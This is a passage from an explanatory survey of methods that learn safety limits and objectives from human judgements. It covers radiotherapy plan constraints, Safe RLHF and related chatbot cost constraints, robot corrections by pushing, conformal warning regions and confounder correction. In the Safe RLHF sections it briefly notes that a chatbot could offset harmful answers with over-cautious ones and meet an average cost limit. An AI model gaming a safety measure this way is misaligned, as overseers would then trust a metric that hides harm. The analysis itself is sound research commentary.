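where ∇f(x⁰) is the direction in which f rises fastest. Lower values of f are better and f is convex, so no plan that meets this requirement can beat x⁰. That makes x⁰ optimal whatever other constraints the algorithm finds. They prove that this excludes no solution of the original problem. The choice of a broken constraint for each rejected plan remains, but with linear constraints the result is a mixed-integer linear programme, a standard type of problem that commercial solvers can handle.

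The extra constraint can rule out better plans for future patients. In the radiotherapy model, f is the sum of the maximum doses to the heart and the left lung, so the constraint requires this sum to be at least as high in every future plan as it was in x⁰. An oncologist would surely welcome a plan that lowered the sum and treated the tumour equally well. The problem comes from the third condition, which assumes that nobody could have improved on x⁰. That may have been true for a past patient, but the next patient's anatomy may allow a better plan.

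### Where to put the limit

Suppose an oncologist looks at only one number, the highest dose to a healthy organ, measured in gray. She accepts plans with doses of 62 and 65 and rejects one with a dose of 71. Any limit from 65 up to just below 71 fits all three judgements, but these limits treat the next plan differently:

| Choice | Limit | Next plan has a dose of 67 | Next plan has a dose of 70 |
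|---|---|---|---|
| Tightest | 65 | Reject | Reject |
| Middle | 68 | Accept | Reject |
| Loosest | Just below 71 | Accept | Accept |

If the oncologist's real limit is 69, the tightest choice wrongly rejects the plan at 67 and the loosest wrongly accepts the plan at 70. The middle choice gets both right, but it would wrongly accept the plan at 67 if her real limit were 66.

Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi choose among the possible constraints by maximising the distance between each rejected plan and the constraint that excludes it. Here that distance is 71 minus the limit, so maximising it gives a limit of 65, the tightest possible. Their method allows other objectives. They acknowledge that an inferred region can fit too tightly around past plans, and suggest leaving a margin around the accepted plans as a simple way to reduce this.

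A tight limit protects the organ, but it may force the planner to give the tumour less radiation than the oncologist would have allowed. It also tends to go uncorrected, because a planner who follows a limit of 65 gray never submits a plan at 67 for the oncologist to accept. The planner could show her a trial plan at 68, which would halve the range of possible limits whether she accepted or rejected it. Three trial plans chosen this way would narrow the range from 6 gray to 0.75.

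The rejected plan may also have had another fault. Suppose it gave part of the tumour only 74 gray, while the accepted plans gave at least 76. A limit on the organ dose can be 6 gray away from the rejected plan, but a limit on the tumour dose can be only 2 gray away. If each constraint covers one measurement, the organ limit scores better on the objective, which counts only the larger distance. Yet the oncologist may have rejected the plan because of the tumour dose and had no objection to 71 gray in the organ. She could easily say which dose was the problem. According to Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi, oncologists tell planners which measurements to adjust after a rejection, but their method doesn't use those instructions.

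### Five plans and a hundred copies

Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi tested the method on five breast cancer patients' plans, four accepted and one rejected. They made 20 synthetic plans from each by randomly changing the doses by up to 20%, and gave each synthetic plan the label of its original. Including the originals, they had 84 accepted and 21 rejected plans. They used the algorithm to infer ten linear constraints on 14 measurements from a random 60% of the plans, then tested the constraints on the rest.

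On average, 98.4% of the test plans that met the inferred constraints were labeled "accepted", and 94.2% of the accepted plans met the constraints. Over 50 random splits of the data, accuracy and related measures averaged between 95% and 100%, whereas a program that accepted every plan would be right 80% of the time. None of the accepted plans met all eight written guidelines.

These results provide little evidence of how well the method would work for new patients. Copies of the same plan appeared in both the training data and the test data, so the algorithm mostly had to classify variations on five plans it had already been trained on. With 14 measurements, a single linear limit can almost always separate one plan from four others, whatever the oncologist's reason for rejecting it. The synthetic plans' labels are also doubtful, because they were copied from the original plans without an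 oncologist seeing the new ones, and a 20% change in a dose might well have changed the verdict. Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi credit the structure of the optimisation model for the method's good performance when trained on only 20% of the plans, but the copies are a simpler explanation.

The test also leaves out how planners would use the constraints. A planner would search for the best plan that the constraints permit, and that plan usually lies on one of the limits. In the dose example, a planner who wanted as much radiation as possible in the tumour would go up to whatever organ limit the algorithm had picked. An error of 3 gray in the limit would then affect almost every plan, even if few past plans fell within those 3 gray. In a better test, oncologists would judge new plans made with the inferred constraints.

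### Safe and unsafe chat answers

Unlike a radiotherapy plan, a chatbot's answer doesn't come with measurements that a developer can set limits on, so the developer first needs a way to turn the answer into a number. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) learned a way to do this from people's judgements.

They built on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and the chatbot then learns to write answers that score highly. A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. For example, clear instructions for a burglary are helpful to the person who asked but harmful to others.

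Dai and colleagues therefore asked 70 trained crowdworkers to judge the two separately. The workers first labelled each answer safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or breaches of privacy, and unsafe otherwise. They then ranked answers to the same question twice, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model C on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels.

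Rankings alone can't support a limit. The cost model treats the probability that a worker considers answer y more harmful than answer y′ as

σ(C(y) − C(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Only the difference between the costs matters, so costs of 2 and 5 explain a ranking exactly as well as costs of 102 and 105. A rule such as "the cost must be at most zero" would have no meaning. The safety labels solve this by adding another term to the loss for each answer:

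−log σ(s · C(y))

Here s is 1 if the worker labelled the answer unsafe and −1 if safe. The term has the same form as a comparison with an imaginary borderline answer with zero cost. Unsafe answers should have positive costs and safe ones negative costs. A safe answer with a cost of 102 adds 102 to the loss, while one with a cost of −3 adds only about 0.05.

The labels also give the costs a rough meaning, because σ(C) estimates the probability that a worker would call the answer unsafe. This probability is about 5% at a cost of −3, 50% at zero and 99% at 5. A limit of zero on each answer therefore treats letting through an unsafe answer and blocking a safe one as equally bad. Someone who considers letting through an unsafe answer 20 times worse would use the pathologist's threshold of 1/21, or a cost of about −3.

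### From every answer to the average answer

Dai and colleagues first wrote their aim as a limit on every answer:

maximise E[R(y, x)] subject to C(y, x) ≤ 0 for every question x and answer y

E stands for the average over questions and answers. They considered this limit too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they replaced it with a limit on the average cost:

maximise E[R(y, x)] subject to E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0

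The chatbot went through three rounds of training. In the first, d was 0, so the average cost had to be at most zero. In the other two, d was 3, so the average cost had to be at most −3.

Training turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable multiplier, as in the first section. The chatbot learns to maximise R − λC, and λ changes as training goes on:

ln λ_new = ln λ + αλ(average cost + d)

With the first round's settings of λ = 1 and α = 0.01, an average cost of 5 raises λ by about 5%, and a cost of −5 lowers it by about as much. Because λ appears on the right side of the update, it changes more slowly when it is small. At λ = 0.1, an average cost of 5 raises it by only 0.5%.

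Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023. Over the three rounds, the share of answers to test questions that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. When people compared the final chatbot with the original, its Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, was 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, that means winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. They also tried seven fixed values of λ, and GPT-4 judged that all of them gave a worse balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

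The constraint doesn't account for all of the drop in harmful answers, because from the second round on the researchers also attacked the chatbot to find questions it answered badly, and added these to the training data. The cost model correctly classified only about 85% of answers as safe or unsafe in the last two rounds, and the crowdworkers agreed with each other on safety only about two-thirds of the time.

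### What an average allows

Suppose a chatbot gives three answers with costs of −3, −3 and 5. The average cost is −1/3, so the chatbot meets a limit of zero on the average even though the third answer is harmful. A limit of zero on each answer would exclude the third one. The inferred limits in radiotherapy likewise apply to each plan.

An average also lets very safe answers offset harmful ones. If safe answers have a cost of −3 and harmful ones a cost of 5, up to 37.5% of answers can be harmful before the average rises above zero. If training lowers the cost of safe answers to −10, perhaps by adding unnecessary warnings, up to two-thirds can be harmful. Dai and colleagues' chatbot gave far fewer harmful answers than this, but the constraint alone didn't guarantee such a low rate.

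A limit on the share of answers with a positive cost would close this loophole, because an answer at −10 would count the same as one at −3. Another option is to keep the training unchanged and add a filter that blocks every answer with a positive cost. Dai and colleagues recommend further checks of this kind, before and after the chatbot answers. A filter applies the limit to each output, but it lets through any harmful answer that the cost model wrongly scores as safe.

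Learning from comparisons can also make the estimated average cost too low. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) compares learned costs with true ones in a simulated task where a few outcomes are far worse than the rest. A standard model trained on comparisons predicted them accurately but underestimated the average cost, so a system could exceed the cost limit while appearing to meet it. This is probably because comparisons contain little information about how much worse a very bad outcome is. If one outcome costs 5 more than another, people should call it worse 99% of the time, and they can hardly do so more often if it costs 50 more.

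Later versions keep much of the original design. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to inputs beyond text, still adjusts its multiplier according to the average cost. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticizes Safe RLHF for the computation needed to train a reward model, a cost model and the chatbot itself. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the chatbot unchanged and balances reward against cost while the chatbot writes.

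### Stricter limits on the cost

A chatbot may meet an average limit on a small sample by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. It trains the chatbot under a deliberately strict limit, then tests it on questions held back from training by calculating an upper bound on the average cost:

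mean cost + t · s/√m

Here s is the standard deviation of the costs, m is the number of answers, and t depends on the confidence the developer wants. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a chatbot. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the probability of returning a chatbot whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most δ, which the developer chooses.

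With costs of −3, −3 and 5 and a δ of 10%, the bound is about 4.7, so the chatbot fails the test. But with 3,000 answers in the same proportions, the bound drops to about −0.25 and the chatbot passes, even though 1,000 of its answers are harmful. A larger sample makes us more certain of the average, but safe answers still offset harmful ones.

In 30 runs with δ at 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a chatbot that exceeded the limit. If its true failure rate were 10%, this would happen only about 4% of the time, so the result fits the proof. Chittepu and colleagues also trained one chatbot with each method at five limits from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF failed at −9 and −12. The researchers warn that the guarantee assumes future questions will resemble those in the data, but users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

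A more basic weakness of the guarantee is that nothing in HC-RLHF's training ties a cost of zero to the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. The method trains its cost model only on rankings and drops the terms that used the safety labels. Chittepu and colleagues still treat answers with a positive cost as harmful. They can guarantee with high confidence that the average cost is below zero, but a developer may be wrong to conclude from this that the answers are safe on average.

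*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) addresses rare but severe harms. Its method, RAD, compares the full range of a new chatbot's harm scores with that of a reference chatbot. Ideally, if each chatbot's answers were ranked from least to most harmful, the new chatbot's score would be no higher than the reference's at any point in the ranking. This condition, called first-order stochastic dominance, would prevent safer answers from making up for more harmful ones.

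RAD uses a looser constraint. It adds up the improvements over the reference and ignores where the new chatbot is worse. Suppose the reference chatbot's costs are −3, −3 and 5, and the new one's are −10, −10 and 20. The two safe answers improve by 7 each. The harmful answer is 15 worse but counts as zero, so the average improvement is 14/3, or about 4.7. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a good score on this measure doesn't prove dominance. They also offer a version that gives more weight to the worst answers. With all the weight on the worst third, the measured improvement in this example would be zero. They report that RAD produced less harmful answers than Safe RLHF, including on a separate set of test questions, while remaining about as helpful.

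### Learning safety without safety labels

Safe RLHF needs separate judgements of safety and helpfulness. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to do without them. They start with ordinary comparisons from people who want different things but object to the same dangers. For example, some drivers prefer a fast route and others a scenic one, but nobody wants to crash. In their model, a person's reward for each step is the sum of a personal term and a shared term. The shared term is −K if the step is unsafe and 0 otherwise.

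Over L steps, the total personal rewards of two courses of action can differ by at most 2L times the largest personal reward for one step. If K is larger than that, everyone prefers any safe course of action to any unsafe one. Lin and Brown prove that, with unlimited data, a single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons will then rank every safe course above every unsafe one.

But that model also learns what the majority wants. Lin and Brown prove that if one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the model ranks all possible courses of action exactly as that group does. With 100 courses of action, the share that guarantees this is between 50% and 99%, depending on how far apart the disputed ones are in the group's ranking. In one simulated task, the majority preferred a speed of 0 and supplied ten times as much data as the others, who preferred a speed of 5. The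 learned model favoured safe movement, but it also rewarded slow movement too much, which would be a handicap in a new task that requires speed.

Lin and Brown therefore use the comparisons to learn a set of skills instead of a safety limit. Each skill reflects what some of the people prefer. For a new task, a second program uses only the task's reward to learn which skill to apply at each moment. Every skill should avoid what everyone considers unsafe, so combinations of skills should avoid it too. In simulated environments, this method greatly reduced safety violations and performed the tasks about as well as methods with access to the true safety signal. A test resembling language-model training was only preliminary.

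The approach depends on everyone recognising the danger. If only the few people with medical training can see that an answer is dangerous, their objections will look like personal preferences. Safety labels from those people would at least record their objections as being about safety. The skills also contain no explicit limit for an expert to read and correct. If a maximum dose were written as 65 gray, for example, an oncologist could say that it should be 68.

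## Corrections and stop signals given to robots

People who work next to a robot can correct it by pushing it. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee to a table and holds it so high that the cup would break if it slipped. A woman sitting nearby pushes the arm down, but the angle of her push also moves it closer to her. She only cares about the height, but the robot's sensors register both changes, and the push doesn't show which one she wanted.

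Robots designed for physical contact usually treat a push as a disturbance. They give way while a person pushes, then return to the planned path, so the person has to keep pushing. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) treat the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective and use it to change how the robot does the rest of the task.

### From a push to new weights

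The designer first gives the robot a list of features, which are numbers that describe a path, such as how close the cup stays to the table. Each feature has a weight that sets how much it should count in the robot's choice of path. If Φ(ξ) is the list of feature values for a path ξ and θ is the list of weights, the robot chooses the path with the highest total θ · Φ(ξ). The weights act more like penalties than hard constraints.

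When the woman pushes, the robot goes through four steps:

1. It bends its planned path ξ_r in the direction of the push to get a corrected path ξ_h. The two ends stay fixed and the points near the push move along with it, so the result is a smooth curve.
2. It calculates the features of both paths and subtracts one set from the other.
3. It adds a fraction α of the difference to the weights.
4. It plans a new path with the new weights and carries on.

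The third step is the update

θ_new = θ_old + α (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

This example of one update uses invented numbers and α = 0.5. Both weights start at zero because the robot initially optimizes only for a short path.

| | Closeness to table | Closeness to person |
|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Corrected path | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Difference | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| New weight | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Losey and colleagues derive this rule by assuming that the person prefers the corrected path to the planned one. They look for weights that make the corrected path score as far above the planned path as possible, but subtract a penalty for moving far from the old weights:

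θ · (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) − ‖θ − θ_old‖² / (2α)

For the table weight, this is 0.4θ − θ², which is highest at θ = 0.2, as in the table. So the update is one gradient step on the difference in score, and α limits how much the robot can learn from one push.

The robot learns weights instead of a path, so the correction also changes how it moves in places where nobody touched it. Losey and colleagues point out that a robot pushed closer to one table will also move closer to a second one. That saves effort if the woman wants cups carried low everywhere. But if the second table is covered in papers, the robot has over-generalised from a correction she gave only at the first.

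In one simulation, a person wanted the robot to avoid carrying coffee over a laptop. The robot did so by itself after four corrections. A robot that only bent its path in the direction of each push, without changing any weights, needed more corrections and more effort from the person.

They then tested the method on ten people with a seven-jointed arm. The arm carried a cup in three tasks and made one mistake in each: it tilted the cup, carried it too high or passed over a laptop. Every participant did each task twice with the learning robot and twice with an ordinary one that returned to its original path. The learning robot needed significantly less force and less interaction time, and followed the desired path more closely. On a seven-point scale, participants rated its understanding of the task at 5.1 and the ordinary robot's at 1.7. They didn't find it more predictable, and one said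 that after a hard push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode".

All ten participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers showed them the desired path before each task. The study therefore shows that people can convey a known goal by pushing the robot, but it doesn't test whether the robot would find the right weights for someone who is still deciding what she wants. Each task also had only one weight to correct, so the robot couldn't mistake a push meant to correct one feature for a push meant to correct another.

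### Learning what nobody meant to teach

In the worked example, the woman wanted the cup lower, but the robot also learned a mistaken weight of 0.1 on being close to her. Losey and colleagues use the term "unintended learning" for cases where the robot changes its weight on a feature that the person never meant to correct. The mistaken weight is half as large as the weight on the cup's height, so it can noticeably affect the next path, which may bring hot coffee towards her. She then has to push the arm away, and that push may disturb the cup's height.

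One remedy is to assume that each push is meant to correct a single feature. The robot then updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. In the example, closeness to the table changed by 0.4 and closeness to the person by 0.2, so the new weights are 0.2 for the table and 0 for the person. The person can still correct several features during a task, but only one at a time.

The one-at-a-time rule also assumes that changing a weight mainly affects its own feature. Losey and colleagues make this assumption because, to identify the intended feature properly, the robot would have to work out how changing each weight would change its best path, which takes too long during a push. They also scale the features to be equally sensitive, because otherwise the largest change might depend on the units.

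The rule fails when the accidental change is larger than the intended one. If the push had changed closeness to the table by 0.2 and closeness to the person by 0.3, the robot would have set the weight on closeness to the person to 0.15 and left the table weight unchanged. Updating both weights would at least have raised the table weight to 0.1.

In simulations where the rule's assumption roughly held, a simulated person wanted the cup lower but tended to pull it towards herself. She had to correct the robot during 5.24 time steps on average when it updated all weights at once, and 3.56 when it updated one at a time. The two methods did equally well when the simulated person pushed perfectly.

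Losey and colleagues also compared the methods with 12 people. The three features in the robot's model were path length, the cup's distance from the table and the cup's tilt. Only the weight for distance from the table was wrong in one task, while the weight for tilt was also wrong in the other.

| Measure | Only table weight wrong | Table and tilt weights wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one at a time | Fewer with one at a time |
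| Match between final and correct weights | No significant difference | Better with one at a time |
| Cup's tilt on the final learned path | Better with one at a time | Better with one at a time |
| Distance from table on the final learned path | Worse with one at a time | Better with one at a time |

In the task with a single error, the rule surprisingly did worse on distance from the table, the only feature that needed correcting. Perhaps some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, so the robot updated its weight for tilt and ignored the change in height. Losey and colleagues suggest that the rule helps more when the person has more to teach, and say its value for simple corrections is unclear.

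Participants felt that the one-at-a-time robot was better at learning what they intended and that they had to undo fewer mistakes. But the researchers had told them which method the robot was using and how it worked, which may have influenced their ratings. The methods did not differ significantly in how long or how hard people pushed, or in the overall quality of the path the robot followed. The evidence that the rule prevents wrong updates is therefore stronger than the evidence that it saves people work.

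### When the robot lacks the right feature

Now suppose the woman wants the arm further away from her but doesn't mind its height. She pushes it away, and it dips towards the table. If the robot has a feature for distance from the table but none for distance from people, it will conclude that she wants the cup lower. The one-at-a-time rule can't help, because the robot can attribute the push only to distance from the table.

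In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues use this example to argue that a robot should check whether any of its features explains a push before learning from it. They assume people don't waste effort, so if the woman had wanted the cup lower, she would have pushed straight down. Most of her force went sideways, so she probably wanted something else.

The robot therefore calculates u*, the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push u. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, estimate the robot's confidence in its features as

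β = k / (2λ (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of directions in which a push can vary and λ sets how much people mind the effort. Suppose k = 2, λ = 1, and the woman pushes with a force of 3 downwards and 4 sideways. Her squared effort is 25. A straight push of 3 downwards would have lowered the cup just as much with a squared effort of 9, so β is 2/32, or about 0.06. If the sideways part had been only 0.5, β would have been 4.

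These values have no absolute meaning, so the researchers collect pushes from people whose intentions they know and measure which values of β are typical when the robot has the relevant feature and when it doesn't. With these data, the robot can estimate the probability q that a known feature explains the new push. It also takes into account how much the features changed. The update then becomes

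θ_new = θ_old + α q (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

With q = 1, this is the ordinary update. If q is 0.1 and the push changes closeness to the table by 0.4, the weight for closeness rises by 0.02 instead of 0.2. The robot then learns very little that is false, although it still doesn't learn to keep its distance from her.

To collect the pushes, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to change the arm's distance from the table, its distance from themselves or the cup's tilt, with one push per run. The robot didn't learn during these runs. The researchers then recalculated β under different assumptions about which features the robot's model included. β was significantly higher when the model included the feature that the person had tried to change. Pushes meant to change a missing feature still changed the included ones considerably, so a robot that learned from every push would often have learned the wrong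 thing.

A user study, also with 12 people, tested the full method in four tasks. Participants corrected the cup's height in two tasks and its tilt in the other two. For each kind of correction, the robot's model included the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. When the feature was missing, the robot that scaled its updates by confidence ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that always made the full update (p = 0.001). When the feature was included, the two did not differ significantly (p = 0.9991).

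Participants also noticed less unintended learning, but they didn't rate the cautious robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is expected if a feature is missing, because ignoring a push prevents further damage but doesn't fix the original fault.

A clumsy push can also produce a low β. Someone who wants the cup lower but pushes at an angle produces the same β as someone who wants it further away. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people push. The robot may therefore ignore corrections from a person with weak or unsteady arms, who may depend on its help more than most. The method also needs calibration data, and the researchers could not yet automate that step.

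The robot can also misinterpret a person when β is high. In another test, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide the arm through a whole movement while keeping the cup away from their bodies, a feature missing from the robot's model. From one starting position, the robot correctly assigned low confidence to every explanation. From another, some participants' paths also happened to avoid a laptop, which was a feature in the model. For one such path, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop. Other participants passed close to the laptop, and the robot's confidence was lower with the combined data.

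This is similar to the pathologist's corrections, where a second case ruled out many possible rules as long as it differed enough from the first. It also limits what the robot can do after it detects a problem. A low β suggests that a feature is missing but doesn't show which one. Bobu and colleagues write that a single correction provides very little data compared with the number of features that might be missing. The woman could instead say "stay away from me", but a robot can also apply a spoken or written comment too broadly.

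### Reading several pushes together

So far, the robot has treated each push as separate evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) shows why this can be misleading. In one example, two robot arms are carrying a bag of groceries towards a wet patch on a table, and a person can push only one arm at a time. She moves one arm away from the wet patch, but this brings it closer to the other arm and squeezes the bag. She then moves the second arm to release the pressure.

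If the robot updates its weights after the first push, it infers that she wants the bag squeezed. The second push may correct this, but by then the robot may have planned a path that crushes the groceries. Waiting until all the corrections are over avoids this, but then the robot learns nothing during the task. The final path may also be misleading, because the arms may be in the right place in some parts of it and hold the bag correctly in others, but never do both at once.

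Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence of corrections so far under each possible set of weights:

D = Σₜ ρ^(K−t) R(ξₜ) − γ Σₜ ‖aₜ‖²

Here K is the number of pushes, ξₜ is the path after push t, R is the score of that path under the given weights, and aₜ is the force of the push. The number γ sets the penalty for effort, and ρ makes older pushes count for less. With ρ = 0.5, three pushes count for 0.25, 0.5 and 1, from oldest to newest.

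The robot then compares D with the highest value that any sequence of K pushes could have reached under the same weights. If the woman had wanted the bag squeezed, moving the second arm away would have been wasted effort, so her sequence would be far from the best one. If she wanted to avoid the wet patch and protect the bag, both pushes make sense. Finding the best sequence takes a lot of computation because the timing and force of every push can vary, so the robot does this in advance for a sample of possible weights.

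In a web-based navigation task and an in-person test with a robot arm, this method outperformed both learning from each push separately and learning only from the final path. It assumes that people also try to keep the intermediate paths reasonable. Someone willing to squash the bag briefly to get the arms past an obstacle would break that assumption.

### A warning region from a few stops

Pushing a robot requires physical contact, which can be dangerous or impossible with a drone. A stop signal is simpler. The person watches the robot, often in simulation, and ends the run when it first becomes unsafe, without having to know what the robot should have done instead.

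*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) turns a small number of stops into a warning region. Each stop gives one error state, a description of the robot's situation at that moment, such as its position and speed. The robot raises an alarm whenever its current state is within a distance r of any earlier error state. The region can have any number of separate parts, unlike the single convex region that the radiotherapy method infers from accepted plans.

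The difficult part is choosing r. With a small value the robot misses dangers, and with a large one it raises alarms everywhere. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting such thresholds, uses the distances between the error states themselves. If the distance measure is symmetric, the procedure comes down to this:

1. Choose the share ε of unsafe runs in which a missed warning is tolerable.
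2. For each of the N error states, find the distance to its nearest neighbour among the others.
3. Sort these distances from smallest to largest.
4. Set r to the distance in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

Suppose a person has stopped a drone nine times, and the sorted distances in metres are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.5. If ε is 20%, the formula gives position 8, so r is 0.6 metres.

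This works because, if a tenth error state comes from the same source as the other nine, each of the ten is equally likely to be the most isolated. The new state falls outside the warning region only if it is one of the two most isolated, so the chance that it falls outside is at most 2 in 10. The argument doesn't depend on how the dangerous states are distributed or on whether distance is a good measure of danger.

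With only nine stops, however, a stricter limit soon becomes useless. At ε = 10%, r is the largest distance, 1.5 metres, so a single isolated error state more than doubles the radius. At 5%, the formula requires a tenth distance, but there are only nine, so the only region that meets the guarantee is the whole space. A useful limit of ε needs at least 1/ε − 1 stops. A limit of 1 in 100, like the one the pathologist might have set on missed tumours, would need 99. Feldman and colleagues designed the method for cases with as few as 25 unsafe examples, for which the strictest useful limit is about 4%.

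The guarantee limits the share of unsafe runs that get no warning. If a drone fails in 5% of its runs and ε is 20%, at most about 1% of all runs should fail without a warning. This limit is an average over the sets of stops that the researchers might have collected, so a particular set may do worse. The guarantee does not limit false alarms. It still holds with a poor distance measure, but the warning region may then be so large that the alarm sounds on most safe flights. The warning may also come late, because the guarantee only ensures that the alarm sounds by the time the person would have pressed stop. She can gain some lead time by stopping runs early or by marking a state from shortly before each failure.

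All of this assumes that future error states are exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that their order carries no information. The robot has to start from similar situations, follow the same control program and be held to the same standard of safety. A drone tested in an empty hall and then flown through a forest would break the assumption, as would a person who becomes stricter after a near miss.

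The guarantee can also fail when the robot acts on the warnings. Feldman and colleagues describe a drone that switches to a backup mode when its planned path enters the warning region, and then steers towards states that were safe in the past. This should prevent many of the old failures, but the drone now flies differently and may fail in new places. The original guarantee applied to the program that the person watched, so the improved program needs its own test.

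Feldman and colleagues report that the warning system, built from a person's labels on videos, could detect when a camera-guided drone would fail to fly through a gate. In 30 real flights across six navigation tasks, they also found that the backup mode made the drone safer. The flights support avoiding the region, but 30 are too few to check a low failure rate. A drone that failed in 5% of flights would have about a one-in-five chance of completing 30 without a failure.

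### One label for a whole run

A stop signal shows when a run became unsafe. If the person only watches recordings and labels each one safe or unsafe, the robot has to work out which moment made the run unsafe. This problem is called credit assignment, and *TraCeS* (2025) addresses it by learning from one label per run how to attribute the unsafe outcome to individual time steps.

This is possible with a simple model that gives each step a safety score between 0 and 1 and multiplies the scores to estimate the probability that the person will label the whole run safe. Training adjusts the scores to fit the labels. For an unsafe run, the loss has the same form as the loss for a marked error span in a translation, with the product of the scores replacing the span's probability.

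Suppose a drone takes off, passes a tree and flies low over a person, and the observer labels the run unsafe. Lowering the score of any of the three steps would explain the label. In a second run, the drone takes off, passes the same tree and lands, and the observer labels it safe. The scores for taking off and passing the tree then have to be high, so the unsafe label is attributed mostly to flying over the person.

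Labels can distinguish between two possible rules only if some runs break one rule but not the other. If the drone always speeds up just before it flies over someone, every unsafe run contains both steps and no safe run contains either. The labels then fit a rule against speeding up as well as they fit a rule against flying over people, however many runs the observer labels. To find out which rule is right, the developer has to show the observer a run in which the drone speeds up over an empty field, or ask what was wrong with the unsafe runs.

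## Corrections to the reasons behind a prediction

A model can make a correct prediction from the wrong evidence, and an expert who checks only its outputs will miss this. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that separated healthy sugar beet leaves from diseased ones with 99% accuracy. It recognised the diseased leaves mostly by the gel underneath them.

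### Leaves on agar

The researchers sprayed plants with spores of a fungus that causes leaf spot. They cut small discs from these plants and from untreated ones, placed the discs on agar, a nutrient gel, and photographed each disc on five consecutive days. This produced 504 images of healthy discs and 1,906 of sprayed ones, only about half of which had visible spots. The camera was hyperspectral, meaning it recorded many narrow bands of light, including some the human eye can't see. The researchers trained one network on these images and another on ordinary colour images made from three of the bands.

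They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on healthy and inoculated leaves, so guessing would score 50%. The colour network reached 89% and the hyperspectral network reached 99%. The 99% seemed suspiciously high for such a difficult task, so the researchers used Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap of the image regions that contributed most to a prediction. They then grouped the heatmaps of all the test images by similarity.

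The heatmaps covered large parts of the leaf for healthy samples but covered the agar for inoculated ones, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The agar around inoculated discs reflected light differently, so the model could identify these samples without using the leaf. A feature like this, which correlates with the right answer in the data but isn't a valid reason for it, is called a confounder. Correcting labels wouldn't help, since nearly all the predictions were already right.

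### What the expert corrects

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed explanatory interactive learning for this situation. In each round, the program selects a case, makes a prediction and shows the expert an explanation. Her task depends on what is wrong:

| Prediction | Explanation | What the expert does |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Nothing |
| Wrong | Assumed to be wrong | Gives the right label |
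| Right | Wrong | Marks the parts that should not have counted |

The program then retrains on her answer and selects another case. Programs of this kind often select the cases they are least certain about, which is a poor way to find a confounder because a network is usually confident when it has a reliable clue. Schramowski and colleagues found the problem by sorting the heatmaps of the whole test set.

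After seeing the heatmaps, their biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason, so she didn't correct leaves one by one either. The researchers made a mask for every image, marking everything outside the leaf. Her correction was close to a general rule that an expert states in advance. The study therefore shows what a network does with complete masks, but not how well it would generalise from a few.

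### Varying the irrelevant part

Teso and Kersting's algorithm, CAIPI, turns a correction into new training examples. If the expert marks the agar as irrelevant, the algorithm makes several copies of the image, changes the agar in each and keeps the label. This makes the agar less useful for predicting the label.

Suppose a simple model calculates a leaf's score as w₁ · spots + w₂ · agar. Two copies of an image have the same spots, but their agar values are 1 and −1. If training gives both copies the same score, then

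w₁ · spots + w₂ = w₁ · spots − w₂

which is possible only if w₂ is zero. Teso and Kersting show that this happens in a linear classifier when both copies lie exactly at the minimum distance it keeps from its boundary.

Teso and Kersting suggest that the algorithm replace the marked part with random values, a different value, or the corresponding part of another image of the same class. The last option would fail for the leaves, because agar from another inoculated sample contains the same clue. Agar from a healthy sample would work much better.

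One test of the method used small pictures of clothes with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the type of garment in the training images but was random in the test images. A simulated user marked every square perfectly. Test accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one altered copy of each training image, and 85% with three or five. The method works with any kind of model, but five copies of each image make the training set six times as large.

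### Penalising the gradient

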